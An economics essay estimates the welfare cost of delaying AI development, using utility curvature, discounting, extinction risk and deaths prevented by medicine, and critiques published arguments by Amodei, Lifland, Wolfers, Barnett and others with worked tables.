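A company developing a technology may know more than its regulator about how dangerous it is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem for a technology that nobody can withdraw once it is in use. People learn about it by using it more widely and by waiting. The company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it tends to go too fast.

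The regulator wants the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can achieve this by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and revising the cap when evidence arrives. Any other policy with the same guarantee would later tempt the regulator to abandon it.

Their result doesn't require diminishing returns. The technology's benefit can rise with its scale linearly or along a curve. The future counts for less because people are impatient. The form of the policy stays the same, but γ affects how strict the cap should be.

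Suppose that a technology will raise consumption a hundredfold if it is safe and kill everyone if it isn't, and that waiting a year would reveal which. People have 40 years to live, and each year is worth six years of consumption, so using a deadly technology costs them 240. If p is the chance that it is deadly, they should wait when

p × 240 > (1 − p) × (loss from a year's delay).

If extra consumption never loses value, the delay means giving up 99 years of consumption, and people should wait only if p is above 29 per cent. That threshold falls to 1.9 per cent at γ = 1 and 0.4 per cent at γ = 2.

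### When danger itself discounts the future

Believing that humanity is in danger can also make people care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a yearly extinction risk of M multiplies the weight of a future benefit by 1 − M for each year until it arrives, just as time preference would. A benefit 50 years away keeps 61 per cent of its weight if M is 1 per cent and 22 per cent if M is 3 per cent. A selfish person's own chance of dying has the same effect. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, births offset individual deaths but not extinction.

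People who become more worried about extinction therefore have less reason to make any investment whose benefits come late, including one in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception for measures that people expect to work, because these also lower the extinction risk by which people discount the future.

If each year of survival is worth 1 and time preference is 1 per cent, the future is worth 1/(0.01 + M), where M is the yearly risk. Cutting that risk from 10 to 9 per cent adds only 0.9, while cutting it from 1 per cent to zero adds 50. But removing the whole 10 per cent adds 91. The paradox is therefore strongest for small improvements in a very dangerous world, and it disappears for measures that remove most of the danger.

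Background risk also lowers the estimated loss from a delay. At γ = 1, delaying 10 per cent growth by a year loses 4 years of consumption, but an extra yearly risk of 3 per cent reduces that loss to 1.6 years. An analyst should include in the discount rate only risks that the decision doesn't affect. Including the danger from AI there and also subtracting it as a chance of catastrophe counts it twice.

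### Why the models disagree

| Model | What the planner or regulator chooses | At a lower γ | At a higher γ | What else drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | AI takeover now or never | Accepts a 45% risk (γ = 1) | Accepts 0.28% (γ = 1.5) | The value of life today |
| Jones | Spending on safety | Up to 4.9% of output a year to remove a 1% risk (γ = 1) | Up to 4.8% (γ = 2) | How much safety money buys |
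| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Consumption to give up for safety | Catastrophe is certain eventually (γ = 1) | Lasting survival is possible (γ above 1) | Whether sacrifice reduces risk |
| Gan, on risk ceilings | Computing power under a risk cap and a deadline | Customers lose about 3% of services over five years (γ = 0) | 13% (γ = 0.5); no limit (γ of 1 or more) | How productive safety research is |
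| Gan, on computing power | Who gives it up for safety | Customers, with no delay (γ = 0) | Partly capability research, with some delay (γ = 0.75) | What customers can use later |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A cap on speed | In the example above, wait if the danger exceeds 29% (γ = 0) | Wait if it exceeds 0.4% (γ = 2) | How fast people learn |

Some of the disagreement has little to do with γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends more on safety as people get richer, while Gan's regulator concentrates safety work near the start. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions. The limit on lost services counts them equally whether customers are rich or poor when they lose them, the danger ends when development does, and safety research depends on its share of computing power rather than the amount. Safety research done early then protects everything that follows, and it uses computing power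 when that power is worth least to customers. If the marginal value of services fell as customers grew richer, there would be more reason to spend on safety later.

Discounting matters most when the harm comes late. Growiec and Prettner's planner can accept certain extinction in the distant future because discounting gives those years almost no weight. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure whether humanity survives at all, so a catastrophe in a thousand years is as bad by their measure as one next year.

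For a decision about delay, the speed at which waiting reduces risk can matter far more than γ. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the same equations imply that the risk would fall only to 72 per cent. At a fiftieth, the pause would not reduce the risk at all, because the small gain in knowledge would only offset an extra year of exposure to existing systems. The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay of 10 per cent growth was only about 0.2 percentage points at γ = 2 and 0.7 at γ = 1. In Gan's scenario, the choice between those two values of γ would therefore determine whether the pause was justified only if safety research were roughly a fiftieth to a twenty-fifth as productive as Gan assumes.

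## A worked estimate of one year's delay, and how to check someone else's

Suppose AI is about to raise the growth of everyone's consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and a policy delays the change by one year. We discount welfare in later years at a rate θ of 2 per cent a year.

The example sorts the world's 8.3 billion people into three groups. About 3.7 billion live on less than $8.30 a day, and the example treats each of them as living on $4 a day. It uses $14 a day for each of the next 2.9 billion and $76 for each of the richest 1.7 billion. These round figures were chosen to match the World Bank's average of about $22 a day.

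### The loss per person

Lost output has no finite total here, because output grows faster than the 2 per cent discount rate. The loss is 22.6 years of a person's present consumption over 40 years, the period used in the table, and 116 years of it over 60 years. The welfare loss does have a finite total, so the welfare columns cover all future years. They are calculated from the growth formula, with each dollar valued at what an extra dollar is worth to that person now.

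| Consumption a year | Lost output | Lost welfare, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,460 | $33,000 | $5,800 | $1,600 | $950 |
| $5,110 | $115,000 | $20,000 | $5,800 | $3,300 |
| $27,740 | $626,000 | $110,000 | $31,000 | $18,000 |

Everyone's income grows at the same rate, so everyone loses the same number of years of their own consumption: 3.96 years if γ is 1, 1.13 if it is 1.5, and 0.65 if it is 2.

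### The loss for the world

The example adds up these losses by measuring them in dollars as valued by someone with average consumption, about $8,100 a year. At γ = 1.5, a dollar counts 13 times as much for the poorest group as for that person, twice as much for the middle group and 0.16 times as much for the richest. Weighted this way, the three groups lose about $80 trillion, $33 trillion and $8 trillion.

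| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output over 40 years | $1,520 trillion | $1,520 trillion | $1,520 trillion |
| Lost welfare from consumption | $267 trillion | $122 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Share of that loss borne by the poorest group | 45% | 66% | 80% |
| Lost welfare, including deaths | $292 trillion | $146 trillion | $161 trillion |
| The same, in years of average consumption per head | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

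The richest group accounts for 70 per cent of the lost output but, at γ = 1.5, only 7 per cent of the welfare loss from forgone consumption.

Raising γ from 1.5 to 2 slightly increases the total loss, because the poorest group's losses count for more. So above 1.5, a higher γ no longer lowers the estimated welfare loss from delay for the world as a whole, although it still does for any one person.

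The dollar totals depend heavily on whose dollar is used to convert welfare into money. If a dollar is valued at what it is worth to someone in the richest group, the loss from consumption at γ = 2 would be $1,590 trillion, more than the lost output. Using only three groups also leaves out some inequality. With the World Bank's finer data, the loss from consumption at γ = 2 would be 2.3 years of average consumption per head instead of 2.0.

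### Adding deaths

About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent half of these deaths as soon as growth sped up, and give each person saved another 20 years. With a year's delay, 31 million people would then lose a total of 620 million years of life.

The example values each of those years at six years of average consumption, or $49,000, regardless of who lives it. Jones's formula doesn't work here because at γ = 2 it gives the lives of the poor a negative value. After discounting, the deaths add $25 trillion, or 0.37 years of average consumption per head. Allowing for higher incomes in the years gained would raise that figure by 16 to 28 per cent, depending on γ.

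On the same assumptions, the whole future with AI is worth about 430 years of average consumption per head at γ = 1.5. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point. At γ = 1, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 points.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the result at γ = 1.5 with deaths included, which is 2.2 years of average consumption per head.

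| Assumption, with its starting value | Values tried | Loss, in years of average consumption per head |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the delay never ends (zero) | 5% | 6.0 |
| γ (1.5) | 1; 2 | 4.3; 2.4 |
| Deaths AI would prevent (half, 20 years each) | None; 90%, 200 years each | 1.8; 3.8 |
| Growth with AI (10%) | 5%; 30% | 1.4; 3.0 |
| Who gets the income and medicine (everyone) | All but the poorest 3.7 billion | 0.8 |
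| θ (2%) | 5%; 1% | 1.5; 2.5 |

The chance that a delay becomes permanent matters most, because never getting the faster growth or the medicine would mean a loss of about 80 years of average consumption per head, 37 times the loss from a year's delay. The choice between a γ of 1 and 1.5 matters second most. The table doesn't show how likely any of these values is, and the 5 per cent chance of a permanent ban is only an illustration.

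### Seven checks

Most published claims about the cost of delay don't include a full calculation. The table lists mistakes to look for, how to recognise them, and how large an error each would cause in the example at γ = 1.5. The error sizes leave out deaths except in the last row.

| Mistake | Sign that it has happened | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting output as welfare | A dollar total with no γ, which keeps growing as the period gets longer | $1,520 trillion instead of $122 trillion |
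| Giving everyone the average income | One figure for income per head, and no mention of the poor | 1.1 years instead of 1.8 |
| Counting curvature twice | A utility function combined with a market interest rate or a Ramsey rate | 0.5 years instead of 1.8, at the Ramsey rate of 17% |
| Not naming the path | "A loss of x per cent of consumption", with no baseline | 7.4% of the accelerated path, but 3.3% of the ordinary one |
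| Borrowing γ from another purpose | A value taken from share prices or health economics | 0.24 years per person instead of 1.13, if γ is 4 |
| Confusing a delay with a forfeiture | The whole value of AI set against a short pause, or an open-ended ban costed as one year | 61 years instead of 1.8, or the reverse |
| Leaving out deaths | No mention of medicine, or deaths with no number of years lost | 1.8 years instead of 2.2, or instead of 3.8 if AI slows ageing |

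### Counting zeros

The economist Justin Wolfers, whose work with Betsey Stevenson found no satiation point in happiness surveys, argues that Americans should be more comfortable with the possibility that slowing AI would cost investors money. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he writes, "do I care that some people lost trillions in 2026? No." He says the costs and benefits of AI itself are far larger, and suggests measuring them in "quadrillions or quintillions of dollars".

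Counting zeros treats all dollars as equal, which amounts to a γ of zero, although the newsletter of five days earlier, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, discussed utility functions. In the worked example, at γ = 1.5, giving everyone unlimited consumption from today, for ever, would be worth about $11 quadrillion more than keeping them at their present level. The welfare gain can therefore be in the quadrillions but not the quintillions, since one quintillion is about 90 times that amount. The comparison with investors' losses still holds, because a few trillion dollars is small next to either figure and most of it belongs to people who are already well off.

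Wolfers knows that dollars are a poor measure of welfare. In *The Kim Kardashian Problem in Welfare Economics* (2026), Wolfers says that a market would sell the last slice of pie to Kim Kardashian, and that calling this "efficient" is an ethical judgement. Adding up lost output involves the same judgement.

Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) calculate the quadrillion-dollar figure in *One Quadrillion Dollars*. If AI permanently raised American productivity by 50 per cent, the country would gain $15 trillion a year. At 5 per cent interest, that stream is worth $300 trillion, and scaling up to the world gives roughly a quadrillion. They wanted to judge whether Anthropic's share price was absurd, and a value in money is the right measure for that purpose.

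The quadrillion is the value of having the gain for ever, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the cost of a delay. A one-year delay would lose about a twentieth of it, or $50 trillion of output. Diminishing marginal utility would then matter much less than in the worked example. For a person whose consumption rises by half, the welfare loss at γ = 1.5 is 0.37 years of present consumption, compared with 0.5 years of lost output.

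### Benefits to people alive today

Matthew Barnett supports faster AI development because of what it would do for "billions of people alive today". In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he lists faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and "much greater product variety". The longtermist argument he rejects gives most weight to the distant future.

Barnett's list is compatible with a fairly high γ, because the diminishing returns to ordinary consumption largely don't apply to medicine and new kinds of goods. A simple CRRA calculation tends to leave out both.

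Using the phrase "billions of people" assumes that the gains would be widely shared. If neither the income nor the medicine reached the poorest 3.7 billion, the loss in the worked example would fall from 2.2 to 0.8 years of average consumption per head.

In online debates, people who share Barnett's concern often compare deaths directly. If AI could have prevented all 62 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause would lead to 620 million deaths, equal to 7.5 per cent of the world's population. A pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save only 83 million lives on average, so it seems to do much more harm than good.

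But most people who die in a given year are old, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. If AI prevented half of the deaths and gave each of those people 20 more years, people would lose 6.2 billion years of life because of the pause. The lower risk of extinction would save at least 3.3 billion, since the average person has about 40 years left. The ratio falls from 7.5 to less than 2. It would rise back towards 7.5 if AI could stop ageing, because everyone who died from any cause would then lose a similarly long life. So the comparison depends much more on what AI could do about ageing than on the number of deaths.

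### A year late, or never

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also begins with the benefits but argues for going slower. He expects that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" and greatly speed up growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For a patient like him, a short delay in medical progress means losing every remaining year of life, and no value of γ makes that loss smaller.

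Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. The case for such a delay doesn't depend on a particular γ. Under the worked example's assumptions, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 percentage point at γ = 1.5, or 1.5 points at γ = 1. A large reduction in any risk above a few per cent would meet either threshold.

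The first essay also distinguishes delay from forfeiture. Amodei says that "not building the technology" would deprive humanity of its benefits, and he treats slowing down as a different choice. The distinction is less clear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls "stopping or pausing" AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "there are great benefits to AI". In the worked example, those benefits are only about a thirty-seventh as strong a reason against a one-year pause as against stopping for good. This doesn't affect his other reason, that authoritarian states might build AI first.

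Someone who thinks a pause would never end can fairly treat the benefits it holds back as lost for good. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that investors would lose confidence, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. The post also treats never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk. But even a long slump need not be permanent, and wolajacy expects computer chips to keep improving during one. If the slump delayed faster growth and better medicine by 20 years, the loss would be about 34 years of average consumption per head. That is a very large loss, but less than half of the 80 years lost if they never came.

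### How long a policy really delays the benefits

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than Amodei. In its reply to his second essay, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. Lifland quotes Amodei's remark about great benefits but responds that we need to buy time and reach a deal with China, and doesn't weigh what people would lose by waiting.

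A ten-year delay to both the growth and the medicine would cost about 19 years of average consumption per head at γ = 1.5, and 40 years at γ = 1. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 4 percentage points at γ = 1.5 and 7 at γ = 1. Many people who worry about AI think the risk is higher than that, so a long delay could be worthwhile at any γ from 1 to 2.

Aiming for a very small risk is harder to justify, because each further year of delay reduces welfare and removes less risk than the year before. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and another year is worth waiting only if it removes at least half a percentage point. If safety work halves the risk every year, people should wait five years, until it is about 0.6 per cent. If safety work removes only a tenth of the risk each year, they should wait about 14 years and accept a risk of nearly 5 per cent.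 To justify waiting longer, a planner would have to give extinction more weight than the deaths and lost consumption in this example, perhaps for the sake of future generations.

Lifland also estimates how far each policy would postpone later milestones, which most arguments about pausing don't do. The milestone closest to a leap in incomes is the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The last column of the table multiplies the delay to that milestone by the 2.2 years lost per year of delay.

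| Policy | Delay to the milestone | Loss in average consumption per head |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model to develop others | 3.5 to 5 months | 8 to 11 months |
| Waiting 14 days | About 4 weeks | 2 months |

The waiting period applies to each new model, so the delays add up to more than any one wait. A single pause, by contrast, can delay progress by less than its own length. Lifland estimates that putting off one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates are uncertain medians from the group's own model, but they show why the length of a pause is a poor guide to the welfare lost. A critic who counted six weeks of lost benefits would overstate the loss at least fourteenfold, and a supporter who counted six weeks of extra safety would make the same mistake.

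The worked example omits the protection that safe superintelligence might give people against other dangers. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, favours a good deal of restraint, but he counts a loss to civilisation's long-term security among "the potential costs of delaying the benefits of safe superintelligence". If safe superintelligence would remove a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, a year's delay would add a loss of 0.4 years of average consumption per head at γ = 1.5, slightly more than the loss from the deaths in the example.
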